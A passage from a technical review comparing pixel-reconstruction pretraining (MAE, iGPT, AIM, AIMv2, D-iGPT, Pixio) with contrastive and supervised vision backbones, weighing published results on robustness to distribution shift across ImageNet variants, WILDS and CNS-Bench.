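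Proteus was trained without DINOv2's training images, yet it matches DINOv2 on renditions and sketches and falls short only on ImageNet-A, by three points. Proteus and the MAE were both pretrained on ImageNet's images, so the gap of about 15 points between them cannot come from the pretraining images. It could come from the pretraining target, or partly from the labelled step, since the MAE was fully fine-tuned and Proteus was not. Proteus also uses slightly smaller patches (14 pixels instead of 16).

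## Autoregressive image models and pixel pretraining on billions of images

Proteus and the MAE of He and colleagues were trained on the same images with different targets. Other groups have kept pixels as the target but replaced ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs with billions of web images. Most of them use autoregressive models, though one recent model is a masked autoencoder. More varied images could well make the features more robust, but they also make it harder to tell how much the objective contributed.

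### Raw pixels: iGPT

This line of work started in 2020 with iGPT, which Chen, Radford and colleagues introduced in *Generative Pretraining from Pixels*. They shrank each image to 32, 48 or 64 pixels on a side and replaced each pixel's colour with the nearest of 512 palette colours. The network reads the pixels row by row from the top left and outputs a probability for each palette colour at the next position. Its architecture doesn't encode the image's two-dimensional layout. Most versions were trained on ImageNet without labels. The largest, with 6.8 billion parameters, was also trained on 100 million web images filtered to resemble ImageNet.

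Linear probes on iGPT worked best on the middle layers and less well towards the end of the network. Chen and colleagues suggest that the first half gathers information about the whole image and the second half uses it to predict the next pixel. The best single layer of the largest model reached 68.7% on ImageNet, and five layers joined reached 72.0%. SimCLR reached 76.5% with 375 million parameters.

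Chen and colleagues also trained the same network to fill in a random 15% of the pixels, as BERT does with words. This version was six points less accurate on ImageNet than the autoregressive one under a linear probe, but about equally accurate after full fine-tuning (66.5% against 66.3%). So iGPT's apparent advantage over masking depended on whether the network was evaluated with a linear probe or fine-tuned, as did the MAE's ranking against MoCo v3. The main experiments use ImageNet and three sets of small photographs (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10) but no shifted test sets, so they provide no evidence about robustness.

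### Patches of web images: AIM

*Scalable Pre-training of Large Autoregressive Image Models* (El-Nouby, Klein and colleagues, 2024) brought the idea up to the scale of language models. Its model, AIM, predicts patches of 14 by 14 pixels instead of single pixels, again row by row. The loss is the squared error on normalised pixel values, as in the MAE. In a strictly autoregressive network, each patch can attend only to earlier patches, which does not suit classification, where the whole image is available. During training, AIM therefore lets a random number of opening patches in each image attend to one another freely, and computes the loss only on the patches after them.

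The order in which a model predicts patches affects its accuracy. A 0.6-billion-parameter model trained on ImageNet reached 77.4% clean accuracy when it predicted patches row by row, 76.3% in a spiral, 76.0% in a checkerboard pattern and 75.7% in a fixed random order. El-Nouby and colleagues found that the better orders spread the difficulty more evenly over the image. In the worse orders, later patches become easy to predict, presumably because their neighbours are already visible, so training does less to make the network represent the image as a whole.

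AIM was pretrained on DFN-2B and ImageNet, with one image in five coming from ImageNet. DFN-2B contains two billion web images, which a filtering network selected from 12.8 billion by how well each image matched its caption. Text therefore influenced the choice of images, even though AIM does not train on text. The larger models processed about five billion images in training, including repeats. About a billion of these were ImageNet images, so each ImageNet photograph appeared nearly 800 times, as often as in the training of many ImageNet-only models.

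El-Nouby and colleagues kept the backbone fixed and trained an attentive probe on it, which is a linear classifier preceded by a small layer that learns how much weight to give each patch. They tested it on 15 datasets, four of which are also in WILDS: iWildCam, Camelyon17, fMoW and RxRx1. The task in RxRx1 is to identify which of 1,139 genetic treatments the cells in an image received, and the shift is between experimental batches.

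They do not state whether the test images come from the shifted parts of these datasets. The test-set sizes they list (14,961 images for iWildCam and 34,904 for Camelyon17) appear to match WILDS's validation sets, which come from unseen cameras and an unseen hospital. If so, the figures below measure accuracy under distribution shift, but on different images from WILDS's official test sets.

| Network | Pretraining images | ImageNet | iWildCam | Camelyon17 | RxRx1 | fMoW |
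|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ViT-B | ImageNet | 80.1 | 58.5 | 93.7 | 6.1 | 57.0 |
| iBOT ViT-L | ImageNet-21K | 83.5 | 61.8 | 94.5 | 5.9 | 60.3 |
| DINOv2 ViT-g | 142 million, curated | 86.4 | 68.2 | 96.5 | 8.0 | 66.7 |
| MAE ViT-H | ImageNet | 80.9 | 58.1 | 94.2 | 5.4 | 56.9 |
| MAE ViT-2B | 3 billion from Instagram | 82.2 | 57.8 | 94.4 | 7.3 | 60.1 |
| AIM, 0.6 billion parameters | DFN-2B and ImageNet | 78.5 | 57.9 | 94.3 | 7.8 | 58.3 |
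| AIM, 7 billion, last layer | DFN-2B and ImageNet | 82.4 | 59.5 | 93.6 | 10.1 | 61.7 |
| AIM, 7 billion, 20th of 32 layers | DFN-2B and ImageNet | 84.0 | 61.4 | 94.2 | 8.4 | 63.5 |

On iWildCam, scaling up pixel prediction helped little. AIM's accuracy rose by 1.6 points, or 3.5 with the better layer, as its parameters increased more than tenfold. The MAE ViT-2B did slightly worse than the MAE ViT-H, despite having about three times the parameters and training on more than 2,000 times as many images. iBOT, a relative of DINO that also predicts the features of hidden patches, matched the largest AIM with about a twentieth of the parameters and 14 million images. DINOv2 did much better than all of them, although it used larger images, which probably helps when the animal is small in the frame.

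The models differ little on Camelyon17, where all except DINOv2 score between 93.6% and 94.5%, and AIM does not improve with size. RxRx1 is the only dataset where AIM leads. Its accuracy there rises with size (7.8%, 9.0%, 9.7% and 10.1% for the four models) and passes DINOv2's, though every figure is low. Pictures of stained cells look very different from web photographs, and the differences between treatments are presumably subtle. Predicting pixels may preserve such detail better than matching two altered views of an image does. AIM's lead may also simply be due to network size.

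We can't calculate effective robustness from these results, because El-Nouby and colleagues report only one figure per dataset, with no separate accuracy for familiar cameras or hospitals. They also did not test on ImageNet's shifted sets.

### Adding captions: AIMv2

AIM's successor, described in *Multimodal Autoregressive Pre-training of Large Vision Encoders* (Fini, Shukor and colleagues, 2024), keeps the pixel target and pairs each image with a caption. The encoder processes the image, and a decoder then predicts the patches in order, followed by the words of the caption. The loss is the usual language-model loss on the words plus a constant times the squared pixel error. Some captions are text found with the images on the web, and others come from a captioning model. Pretraining used 12 billion image-caption pairs from public and private collections.

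Adding captions to pretraining improved ImageNet accuracy with the same kind of attentive probe. AIMv2 with 0.6 billion parameters reached 87.5%, against 84.0% for the 7-billion-parameter AIM. The gain did not extend to the three WILDS datasets compared, which did not include iWildCam. AIMv2 scored 93.3% on Camelyon17, 5.8% on RxRx1 and 62.2% on fMoW, while AIM scored 94.2%, 8.4% and 63.5%. Captions describe things that people photograph and write about, so they may add little for tissue, cell and satellite images.

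Fini and colleagues observe that models trained without text do better on the medical datasets. This holds on RxRx1, where the MAE, AIM and DINOv2 score between 7.3% and 9.0%, while the purely contrastive image-text models score between 4.5% and 6.1%. It is less clear on Camelyon17, where DFN-CLIP, one of those image-text models, scores 95.7%, higher than AIM or the MAE and almost as high as DINOv2.

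The pixel loss improves AIMv2's accuracy on ImageNet. When Fini and colleagues removed it and trained on captions alone, accuracy fell at every model size and data size they tried. They made this comparison only on ordinary ImageNet images, so it does not show whether the pixel loss also improves robustness to distribution shift.

### Predicting CLIP's features: D-iGPT

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Rejuvenating image-GPT as Strong Visual Representation Learners*, changed the prediction target instead. Their model, D-iGPT, divides an image into four squares of 112 by 112 pixels and puts them in random order. From the squares seen so far, one small decoder predicts the CLIP features of the next square, and a second predicts those of the squares already seen. The loss measures the angle between the predicted and true feature vectors. They pretrained the model on ImageNet for 300 passes,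 then fine-tuned the whole network with labels.

D-iGPT is the only one of these autoregressive models with published results on a range of shifted ImageNet sets:

| Size | Pretraining | Clean | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | None (DeiT, supervised) | 81.2 | 70.6 | 27.9 | 45.4 | 32.3 |
| | MAE | 83.6 | 72.9 | 33.6 | 50.0 | 36.4 |
| | TinyMIM | 85.0 | 75.3 | 43.0 | 54.6 | 41.0 |
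| | BEiT v2 | 85.5 | 76.2 | 54.0 | 61.7 | 45.9 |
| | D-iGPT | 86.2 | 76.4 | 56.3 | 64.3 | 48.5 |
| ViT-L | MAE | 85.9 | 76.5 | 56.3 | 61.0 | 45.6 |
| | BEiT v2 | 87.3 | 78.3 | 68.6 | 70.3 | 53.7 |
| | D-iGPT | 87.8 | 79.6 | 73.0 | 80.5 | 60.3 |

The ViT-L D-iGPT is far more robust than the MAE of the same size. With a logit slope of 1, its higher clean accuracy would predict about 65% on ImageNet-R and 50% on ImageNet-Sketch, but it scored 80.5% and 60.3%. The ImageNet-R score is surprisingly high, though. D-iGPT gained 16 points on that benchmark between ViT-B and ViT-L, while the MAE gained 11 and BEiT v2 gained 9, and Ren and colleagues do not explain the difference.

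These results provide little evidence about reconstruction, because D-iGPT, like BEiT v2, takes its targets from CLIP. TinyMIM also learns from another network's features, but its teacher is an MAE. At ViT-B, BEiT v2 has only half a point more clean accuracy than TinyMIM, but it leads by 11 points on ImageNet-A, seven on ImageNet-R and five on ImageNet-Sketch. The two methods differ in other ways, including the length of pretraining, but the teachers' training data are the most likely cause of such large gaps.

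D-iGPT's teacher was probably trained on even more data. The 86.2% for ViT-B matches the result for the version whose targets came from OpenCLIP-H, a reimplementation of CLIP trained on about two billion image-caption pairs.

Ren and colleagues trained an autoregressive ViT-B on raw pixels as a control. After fine-tuning, it reached 82.0% on clean ImageNet, against 83.2% for an MAE. El-Nouby and colleagues had found the opposite order with a frozen backbone, where autoregressive prediction reached 78.2% and masking 77.8%. This resembles iGPT's results, in which fine-tuning removed the autoregressive advantage. Neither comparison includes shifted images, so these papers don't test whether predicting pixels in order gives more robust classifiers than masking them.

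### A masked autoencoder at web scale: Pixio

*In Pursuit of Pixel Supervision for Visual Pre-training* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces Pixio, which hides patches and predicts their pixels as the MAE does, but with three changes to the design.

- The decoder has 32 blocks instead of eight. In the original ViT-H MAE the best features sit well before the last of its 32 blocks, which fits He and colleagues' account of why decoder depth matters. In a test on ImageNet-21K, the deeper decoder raised ImageNet accuracy from 35.3% to 55.8%.
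- The program hides squares of four by four patches, so the network can no longer fill a gap by copying from the patch next door. Even squares of two by two raised accuracy by 19 points with the original decoder.
- The encoder has eight class tokens instead of one. A class token is an extra vector that passes through the encoder along with the patches and collects information about the whole image. Going from one to four raised accuracy from 63.3% to 75.1%.

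These accuracies come from a nearest-neighbour test, which gives each test image the most common label among the ten training images with the most similar features. The test involves no training, so it disadvantages an MAE even more than a linear probe does.

Yang and colleagues filtered their two billion web images by reconstruction loss. They first trained a Pixio on the raw collection and recorded its loss on every image. They then kept an image if its loss was at least as large as a random number between 0 and 1, so an image with a loss of 0.8 had an 80% chance of staying. This thinned out plain product pictures, which are easy to reconstruct. Pages of text are hard to reconstruct but not very varied, so a second filter removed images with few colours. The largest Pixio has 5.4 billion parameters, and the team trained smaller networks to copy its features.

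They claim that Pixio matches or outperforms DINOv3, the 2025 successor to DINOv2, at similar scale. The main comparison sets a Pixio of 631 million parameters against a DINOv3 of 841 million:

| Task | Measure | Pixio | DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth from one indoor photograph (NYUv2) | error, lower is better | 0.268 | 0.320 |
| Labelling every pixel (ADE20K) | overlap with the true regions, % | 53.6 | 52.3 |
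| The same on satellite images (LoveDA) | overlap with the true regions, % | 54.7 | 55.3 |
| Camera position from two views (ScanNet++) | accuracy, % | 80.5 | 68.5 |
| Robot control (average of four benchmarks) | score | 78.4 | 75.3 |

None of these tasks is image classification, and Yang and colleagues report classification results only on ordinary ImageNet. There, Pixio trails DINOv3 under a linear probe, though the gap narrows considerably when the last encoder block is also trained. The claim is therefore not evidence that pixel prediction gives classifiers as robust as DINOv3's.

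One of the depth experiments does involve a shift. Yang and colleagues trained the whole network on five synthetic datasets and tested it on datasets it had not seen, most of them real photographs. Pixio had lower error than DINOv3 on DIODE, a collection of indoor and outdoor scenes, and nearly matched it on a broad test of which of two points is nearer (97.3% against 97.5%). On KITTI, a set of driving scenes, Pixio was slightly worse than DINOv3 and clearly worse than DINOv2. Yang and colleagues attribute DINOv2's better result to its pretraining data, which include over a million street images from the Mapillary collection.

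### How much the pretraining images explain

The KITTI result illustrates a general problem with comparing models at this scale. A network pretrained on street scenes does well on new street scenes, whatever its objective. Similarly, a model pretrained on web images, which include drawings and other renditions, can gain on ImageNet-R or ImageNet-Sketch because it has already seen similar pictures. That gain is useful, but a supervised or contrastive model pretrained on the same images might have made it too.

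Yang and colleagues measured the effect of the images directly by training one design on different collections, for five billion views each:

| Pretraining images | ImageNet accuracy (nearest neighbours) | Depth error (NYUv2) | Pixel labelling (ADE20K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1.3 million | 77.2 | 0.395 | 42.9 |
| ImageNet-21K, 13 million | 75.2 | 0.360 | 44.8 |
| Web, 2 billion, unfiltered | 54.2 | 0.351 | 44.7 |
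| Web, 2 billion, filtered | 59.5 | 0.321 | 46.8 |

Pretraining on the filtered web images instead of ImageNet lowered ImageNet accuracy by 17.7 points and improved accuracy on the other two tasks. The three design changes together raised ImageNet accuracy by 21.6 points when both the old and the new design learned from the filtered web images. The choice of images thus mattered almost as much as the redesign, and whether a set of images helped or hurt depended on how closely it resembled the test images. Nearest-neighbour accuracy probably exaggerates the effect, because it depends on which differences between images the features emphasise. A trained head could correct some of that emphasis.

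The effect is smaller for AIM, which was evaluated with a more forgiving readout. A 0.6-billion-parameter AIM averaged 73.5% over the 15 datasets after pretraining on ImageNet, 74.5% after pretraining on the two billion web images of DFN-2B, and 75.6% after pretraining on DFN-2B with a small share of ImageNet images mixed in. ImageNet is itself one of the 15 datasets, and El-Nouby and colleagues do not break these averages down by dataset, so it is unclear whether accuracy improved on the shifted datasets.

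The joint-embedding models have the same problem, perhaps to a greater degree. According to Yang and colleagues, the pretraining data for DINOv2 and DINOv3 include benchmark training sets and pictures retrieved for their similarity to benchmark images. ImageNet photographs are repeated so often that they make up about 10% of DINOv3's training images. This selection may explain part of DINOv2's lead over AIM on iWildCam, and image size may explain another part. When Fini and colleagues raised the image size of their largest AIMv2 from 224 to 448 pixels, accuracy rose from 64.2% to 66.1% on fMoW and from 7.3% to 9.5% on RxRx1. The RxRx1 gain is as large as most of the differences between objectives on that dataset.

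The web-scale results are thus compatible with pixel prediction improving robustness, leaving it unchanged, or slightly reducing it. An experiment that would distinguish these possibilities would train a masked autoencoder, an autoregressive model and a contrastive model of the same size on the same web images, give all three the same labelled training, and test them on shifted datasets. The JFT-300M experiment of Mishra and colleagues comes close, but it did not include an autoregressive model.

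## Independent comparisons of many pretrained models

Training every kind of model on the same web images would take a great deal of compute. It takes less to adapt backbones that other groups have already published to the same labelled task. Researchers who do this usually have no pretraining method of their own to defend, so they have little reason to tune one backbone more than another. Their comparisons are still affected by every difference in how the backbones were pretrained, such as how long the pretraining lasted and how it altered the images.

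Three independent comparisons include a masked autoencoder. Their main results all concern the same network, a ViT-B pretrained on ImageNet without labels, the smallest of the three sizes that He and colleagues built. A fourth comparison, by Singh and colleagues, studies learning from few labels. It has no reconstruction model in its main experiments, but it helps explain why the other three disagree.

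### Shifted versions of ImageNet

In *Battle of the Backbones*, Goldblum, Souri and colleagues compared published backbones in more than 1,500 training runs. They tested sixteen pretrained backbones on classification under shift, including ResNets, ViTs, ConvNeXts and SwinV2s (transformers that compare patches within local windows). Only the MAE learned by reconstruction, while the others learned from class labels, captions, depth maps or matched views of an image. The team also tested a backbone from Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image generator, which learned a task related to reconstruction, but they tested it as a classifier only on unshifted images.

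They fine-tuned the whole network on ImageNet for 100 passes, using the same image augmentations as He and colleagues, and tried the same number of training settings for every backbone. For networks trained on ImageNet's labels from the start, they took clean accuracy from a public model library, so the training recipes for those networks vary. The table shows the six ViT-Bs and one convolutional network of similar size.

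| Backbone | Pretraining | Clean | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | MAE | 83.4 | 73.5 | 36.2 | 48.8 | 34.8 |
| ViT-B | DINO | 83.4 | 72.7 | 35.3 | 49.2 | 36.5 |
| ViT-B | MoCo v3 | 82.9 | 72.7 | 32.6 | – | – |
| ViT-B | Supervised, ImageNet | 79.2 | 66.5 | 14.9 | 38.0 | 28.0 |
| ViT-B | Supervised, ImageNet-21K | 84.5 | 74.0 | 43.2 | 56.8 | 43.2 |
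| ViT-B | CLIP, two billion captioned images | 85.2 | 75.4 | 46.6 | – | – |
| ConvNeXt-B | Supervised, ImageNet | 83.9 | 74.1 | 41.9 | 51.1 | 37.3 |

The table omits four published figures, the accuracies of MoCo v3 and CLIP on sketches and renditions, because they are probably errors. According to these figures, both models are more accurate on sketches than on renditions, while the other 14 backbones all do at least ten points better on renditions.

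The MAE and DINO have almost the same clean accuracy (83.41% and 83.40%), so we can compare their accuracies under distribution shift directly, without a fitted line. The MAE is ahead by 0.8 points on ImageNet-V2 and 0.9 on ImageNet-A, and behind by 0.4 on ImageNet-R and 1.8 on ImageNet-Sketch. Only the difference on sketches is clearly larger than the chance variation expected from test sets of this size. This agrees with the developers' tables, where the two methods also scored almost the same on renditions and sketches.

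The line that Recht and colleagues fitted predicts 72.4% on ImageNet-V2 for a network with 83.4% clean accuracy. The MAE lies 1.1 points above that prediction and DINO 0.3 points above it. The supervised ConvNeXt-B lies 1.2 points above its own prediction, so a small positive value doesn't indicate that reconstruction helps.

The MAE looks far better than the supervised ViT-B, but that network has a clean accuracy of only 79.2%. With a logit slope of 1, the difference in clean accuracy predicts that the MAE will score 44.8% on ImageNet-R and 34.0% on ImageNet-Sketch. It scores 3.9 and 0.8 points higher than that. The MAE scored lower than predicted on both sets when compared with the stronger supervised ViT-B that He and colleagues trained, so the apparent benefit again depends on which supervised network it is compared with.

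Goldblum and colleagues themselves judge the MAE less favorably, writing that backbones with a generative objective, meaning the MAE and Stable Diffusion, had "comparatively inferior performance". Their judgment covers many tasks. They converted each result to a z-score, the number of standard deviations above or below the mean of all backbones on that task, and then averaged the z-scores.

One of the tasks was image retrieval, in which a program ranks pictures by the similarity of their frozen features, without training a head. On photographs from ObjectNet, the MAE scored 0.4 out of 100 for the quality of its rankings, while DINO and the supervised ViT-B both scored 4.6. This poor result did not carry over to classifiers fine-tuned on ImageNet, where the MAE came seventh of 16 on both ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-A. Five of the six backbones ahead of it had been trained on data beyond ImageNet.

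The MAE did much worse on a different kind of shift. In VisDA, the labelled images are about 152,000 computer renderings of 12 kinds of object, and the test images are about 55,000 real photographs of the same kinds. The MAE reached 48.9%, compared with 60.0% for DINO, 57.2% for MoCo v3 and 63.6% for the ViT-B supervised on ImageNet. A plausible reason is that an MAE depends more on labelled training to learn to distinguish objects, and here the labelled images were all renderings. DINO and the supervised network could already distinguish many real objects before they were trained on the renderings.

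The VisDA recipe is also somewhat suspect, because every backbone got the same step size, 0.001, and ten passes through the data, without a search. A ResNet-50 pretrained with CLIP ended at 22.0%, no better than one that started from random weights (22.1%), so the step size was evidently unsuitable for some backbones. It should have suited the MAE better, since 0.001 was also the MAE's best step size on ImageNet, where CLIP's was 0.0001. But the ImageNet batches were larger, and the best step size can change with batch size.

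### Generated images with graded shifts

Collections such as ImageNet-R mix many kinds of change and have no scale of severity. In *CNS-Bench*, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) generated test images with Stable Diffusion so that they could control the type and severity of each shift. For each ImageNet class and each shift, they trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that adds the shift, such as heavy snow, to pictures of that class. Scaling these weights up or down makes the shift stronger or weaker, so a dog in the same pose can appear in a light dusting of snow or be almost hidden by it.

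The benchmark has 14 shifts at five strengths, with about 32,000 images at each strength. Eight of the shifts are styles, including cartoon, pencil sketch and tattoo, and six are weather conditions: snow, rain, fog, smog, dust and sandstorm. The images cover 100 of ImageNet's classes, but the classifiers choose among all 1,000. Because a strong shift can destroy the object, the team filtered out images that no longer resembled their class according to CLIP and DINOv2. In a user study, about 1% of the remaining images did not show the right class.

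Dünkel and colleagues tested more than 40 classifiers, most of them downloaded ready-made. Their summary measure is the relative mCE of Hendrycks and Dietterich, calculated over these 14 shifts and not converted to percent. A score of 1 means that a classifier loses as much accuracy as AlexNet does, and lower is better. These are the scores for classifiers that share the ViT-B architecture:

| Pretraining or recipe | Relative corruption error |
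|---|---|
| DeiT3, a recent supervised recipe | 0.610 |
| DINO | 0.636 |
| MoCo v3 | 0.669 |
| Supervised, ImageNet-21K | 0.722 |
| MAE | 0.732 |
| Supervised, ImageNet, older recipe | 0.926 |

The paper concludes that pretraining without labels improves robustness more than additional labelled data does. That holds for DINO and MoCo v3 but not for the MAE, which is marginally worse than the network supervised on ImageNet-21K. The MAE does beat the older supervised network by a wide margin, both here and in a smaller test on snow and cartoon images, where its accuracy fell by 5 points and the supervised ViT's by 7. But DeiT3, which also uses only labels, beats every other model in the table. The gap between these two supervised recipes (0.316) is more than three times the gap between the MAE and DINO (0.096).

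The MAE trails DINO here, although the two were level on ImageNet-R. Several of the weather shifts reduce contrast and blur detail, much as the corruptions in ImageNet-C do, so the blurring and recolouring in DINO's pretraining may help on both. The filter could also contribute, because it keeps images that remain similar to the unshifted original according to DINOv2, and those may be easier for a related model such as DINO. If the first explanation is right, breaking the scores down by shift should show the MAE's deficit concentrated in fog, smog and dust.

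### Birds, satellites, tissue and camera traps

In practice, engineers often fine-tune a backbone on a much smaller labelled dataset whose classes differ from ImageNet's. *An Empirical Study on Distribution Shift Robustness* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2022) did this with seven backbones on five datasets, three of which (FMoW, Camelyon17 and iWildCam) are from WILDS.

- Waterbirds contains pictures of birds that its makers cut out and pasted onto photographs of land or water. In training, 3,498 landbirds appear on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water, but only 184 landbirds appear on water and 56 waterbirds on land. The score is accuracy in the worst of these four groups, so it penalises a classifier that relies on the background.
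- DomainNet contains the same categories of object in six styles, among them paintings, clip art and photographs. Liu and colleagues trained on five styles, tested on the sixth, and repeated this for each style.

They fully fine-tuned every backbone with each of five training methods: ordinary training with standard image alterations, Mixup, GroupMix, GroupDRO and CORAL. GroupMix is a version of Mixup that gives small groups more weight, GroupDRO raises the weight of whichever group currently has the highest loss, and CORAL penalises differences between groups in the mean and covariance of the features. With repeated runs, this came to 1,330 models. On the WILDS datasets they chose settings on shifted images, as Shi and colleagues did.

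The table gives the published results averaged over the five training methods. The scores are worst-group accuracy for Waterbirds, worst-region accuracy for FMoW, macro F1 for iWildCam and ordinary accuracy for the other two datasets. "21K" stands for ImageNet-21K.

| Backbone | Pretraining | Waterbirds | FMoW | Camelyon17 | iWildCam | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | MAE | 82.3 | 39.3 | 94.3 | 24.9 | 40.4 |
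| ViT-B | MoCo | 84.8 | 36.1 | 91.5 | 29.4 | 44.9 |
| ViT-B | Supervised | 81.7 | 35.3 | 92.4 | 36.6 | 46.5 |
| ViT-B | Supervised, 21K | 89.5 | 38.9 | 93.2 | 35.4 | 47.1 |
| ResNet-50 | MoCo | 85.6 | 36.6 | 90.5 | 33.1 | 41.1 |
| ResNet-50 | Supervised | 83.1 | 35.6 | 82.2 | 29.8 | 38.4 |
| ResNet-50 | Supervised, 21K | 85.3 | 37.7 | 91.7 | 38.0 | 47.7 |

The MAE ranks first on satellite images and tissue slides, sixth on Waterbirds and DomainNet, and last on camera traps. No other backbone's rank varies as much between datasets.

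Its result on Camelyon17 is the most convincing. The MAE had the highest accuracy on the unseen hospital with four of the five training methods, and with the fifth, ordinary training, it trailed the ViT-B pretrained on ImageNet-21K by 0.2 points. It was also steady. Its accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.7% whichever method the team used, and its standard deviation over five runs never exceeded 0.7 points, whereas the supervised ResNet-50's reached 11.6. Scatter between runs is a known problem on this dataset, so an engineer who can afford only one training run would value the steadiness as much as the two- or three-point lead over the other ViT-Bs pretrained on ImageNet. (Three rows of the published Camelyon17 table have identical figures for mixup and CORAL, down to the standard deviation. That looks like a copying error, but the MAE's row is not among them.)

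On FMoW, the MAE beat both other ViT-Bs pretrained on ImageNet by about three to four points in the worst region, and it led them with all five training methods. Its advantage over the network pretrained on ImageNet-21K is doubtful. With ordinary training, the MAE scored 39.1% in the worst region and the ImageNet-21K network scored 37.9%, but over all regions the MAE scored 58.1% and the ImageNet-21K network 59.2%. These gaps are about as large as the variation between runs.

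Both leads might reflect higher accuracy in general rather than robustness. Miller and colleagues found that on FMoW, accuracy without a shift predicts accuracy under shift almost perfectly. Goldblum and colleagues' tests without a shift provide a weak check on this explanation. On EuroSAT (satellite images), their fine-tuned MAE scored 95.5%, level with DINO (95.6%) and below MoCo v3 (96.7%). On chest X-rays it scored 88.0, slightly above the other ViT-Bs (86.8 to 87.7). The MAE therefore has no large general advantage on satellite or medical images, but neither task is close enough to FMoW or Camelyon17 to show whether general accuracy explains the leads.

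On iWildCam, by contrast, the MAE came last with every training method. With ordinary training, its macro F1 was 28.4, compared with 38.9 for the supervised ViT-B. On DomainNet, the MAE scored 43.6% with ordinary training, about four points below both the supervised ViT-B and the one pretrained with MoCo.

Waterbirds is the dataset closest to the planted shortcuts of Shi and colleagues, and fine-tuning mattered more there than pretraining. With ordinary training, worst-group accuracy was 84.7% for the MoCo ViT-B, 81.7% for the MAE and 76.3% for the supervised ViT-B. With GroupDRO, which prioritizes the rare groups during fine-tuning, the three scored 86.7%, 87.4% and 87.0%. This removed nearly all of the eight-point spread between pretraining methods. Even in ordinary training, Liu and colleagues drew the same number of images from each group for every batch. Training on the raw mixture would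 have encouraged the models more strongly to use the background.

### What separates the good results from the bad ones

Liu and colleagues explain the pattern by the type of image. Tissue slides and satellite images are "dense", meaning that the evidence for the label is spread over the picture and no single object dominates. Camera-trap photographs, bird pictures and DomainNet images show an object on a background. They argue that reconstructing patches teaches features that suit dense images, while recognising objects under a shift needs high-level features that come from labels. They recommend a patch-based method such as the MAE for dense images, and a supervised backbone pretrained on as much data as possible for images of objects.

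The variance objection leads to a similar prediction, since Balestriero and LeCun found that the mismatch between reconstruction and classification grew with busier backgrounds. A tissue slide contains little that a pathologist would call background, but in a camera-trap photograph the animal may fill only a small corner, so most of an MAE's loss comes from the grass and trees around it. This would explain why the MAE does so badly on iWildCam, worse than on DomainNet.

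A third explanation is that supervised backbones have already learned much of what some of the datasets require. ImageNet's labels include many animals and everyday objects, so learning them gives a network a head start on iWildCam and DomainNet, but not on tumours or land use. Among the ViT-Bs pretrained on ImageNet, the supervised model ranks first on both iWildCam and DomainNet, followed by MoCo and then MAE. The ranking is the same for how directly each pretraining method trains the network to tell objects apart.

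These explanations are hard to separate with five datasets, because the dense datasets are also the ones without ImageNet's objects. A dataset of dense images whose classes ImageNet covers, such as materials or landscapes, would help, as would an object dataset far from ImageNet, such as industrial parts.

The type of head does not explain the pattern by itself. Full fine-tuning usually favours the MAE over contrastive methods, as it does on FMoW and Camelyon17, but the MAE's worst result also came from full fine-tuning. The type of head does explain some differences from studies that kept the backbones frozen. On FMoW, a much larger MAE only matched a DINO ViT-B under El-Nouby and colleagues' attentive probe, and the older autoencoders of Shi and colleagues came last.

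iWildCam shows a sharper conflict. Under El-Nouby and colleagues' probe the MAE ViT-H was nearly level with DINO, yet the fine-tuned MAE ViT-B of Liu and colleagues was last by several points. Model size and readout both differ, and so does the score. The subsets that Singh and colleagues drew from iWildCam imply that its most common category accounts for about 48,000 of the 129,809 training images, while some species have very few. Accuracy over all images mostly reflects the common categories, whereas macro F1 is sensitive to the rare ones, so a backbone that needs many labelled examples to learn a class does worse on it.

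The search for training settings may also have put the MAE at a slight disadvantage. On ImageNet, Goldblum and colleagues found that the MAE's best step size was 0.001 with batches of 1,024 images, similar to the best value for networks that start from random weights. Engineers often scale the step size in proportion to the batch size, which would give about 0.000125 for the batches of 128 that Liu and colleagues used on Waterbirds. The largest value in their search was 0.00008. That is not much lower, and Waterbirds is a much smaller dataset than ImageNet, so this can hardly account for a ten-point deficit on camera traps. It does show that using the same recipe for every backbone can still favor some over others.

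### With few labelled images

If an MAE needs the labelled step more than its rivals do, it should lose ground when labels are scarce. Goldblum and colleagues fine-tuned the same ViT-Bs on 1%, 10% and all of ImageNet's labelled images, and also fitted linear probes. These are clean accuracies:

| Pretraining | Linear probe, all labels | Fine-tuned, 1% | Fine-tuned, 10% | Fine-tuned, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
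| MAE | 67.7 | 56.0 | 72.9 | 83.4 |
| MoCo v3 | 76.0 | 62.9 | 74.8 | 82.9 |
| DINO | 77.3 | 63.9 | 75.9 | 83.4 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 66.4 | 78.7 | 85.2 |

The MAE trails DINO by 7.9 points with 1% of the labels and by 3.1 with 10%, but does not trail it with all of them. The team did not test the classifiers trained on the smaller subsets on shifted images. If they follow the usual linear trend, in which each additional point of clean accuracy comes with about 1.1 points on ImageNet-V2, an MAE with 1% of the labels would be nearly nine points behind DINO there. It would need a large gain in effective robustness to close that gap.

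Singh and colleagues measured accuracy under distribution shift with few labels on ImageNet, iWildCam and Camelyon17. In their basic comparison, they froze each backbone and trained a small classifier on one to about 13 images per class for ImageNet; 1,370, 12,973 or 25,931 images for iWildCam; and 3,000, 15,000 or 30,000 images for Camelyon17. The backbones had learned from labels, captions or matched views. The closest to a masked autoencoder was MSN, which isn't trained to reconstruct pixels.

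These are their results for ViT-Bs on the two WILDS datasets, averaged over the three amounts of labelled data. The score is accuracy averaged over classes.

| Pretraining | iWildCam, clean | iWildCam, shifted | Camelyon17, clean | Camelyon17, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO, ImageNet | 27.4 | 19.8 | 86.9 | 84.3 |
| MSN, ImageNet | 24.8 | 19.7 | 86.4 | 78.8 |
| Supervised, ImageNet | 22.3 | 18.6 | 83.4 | 83.2 |
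| Supervised, ImageNet-21K | 16.8 | 16.9 | 85.2 | 81.1 |
| CLIP | 23.8 | 19.1 | 84.9 | 77.3 |

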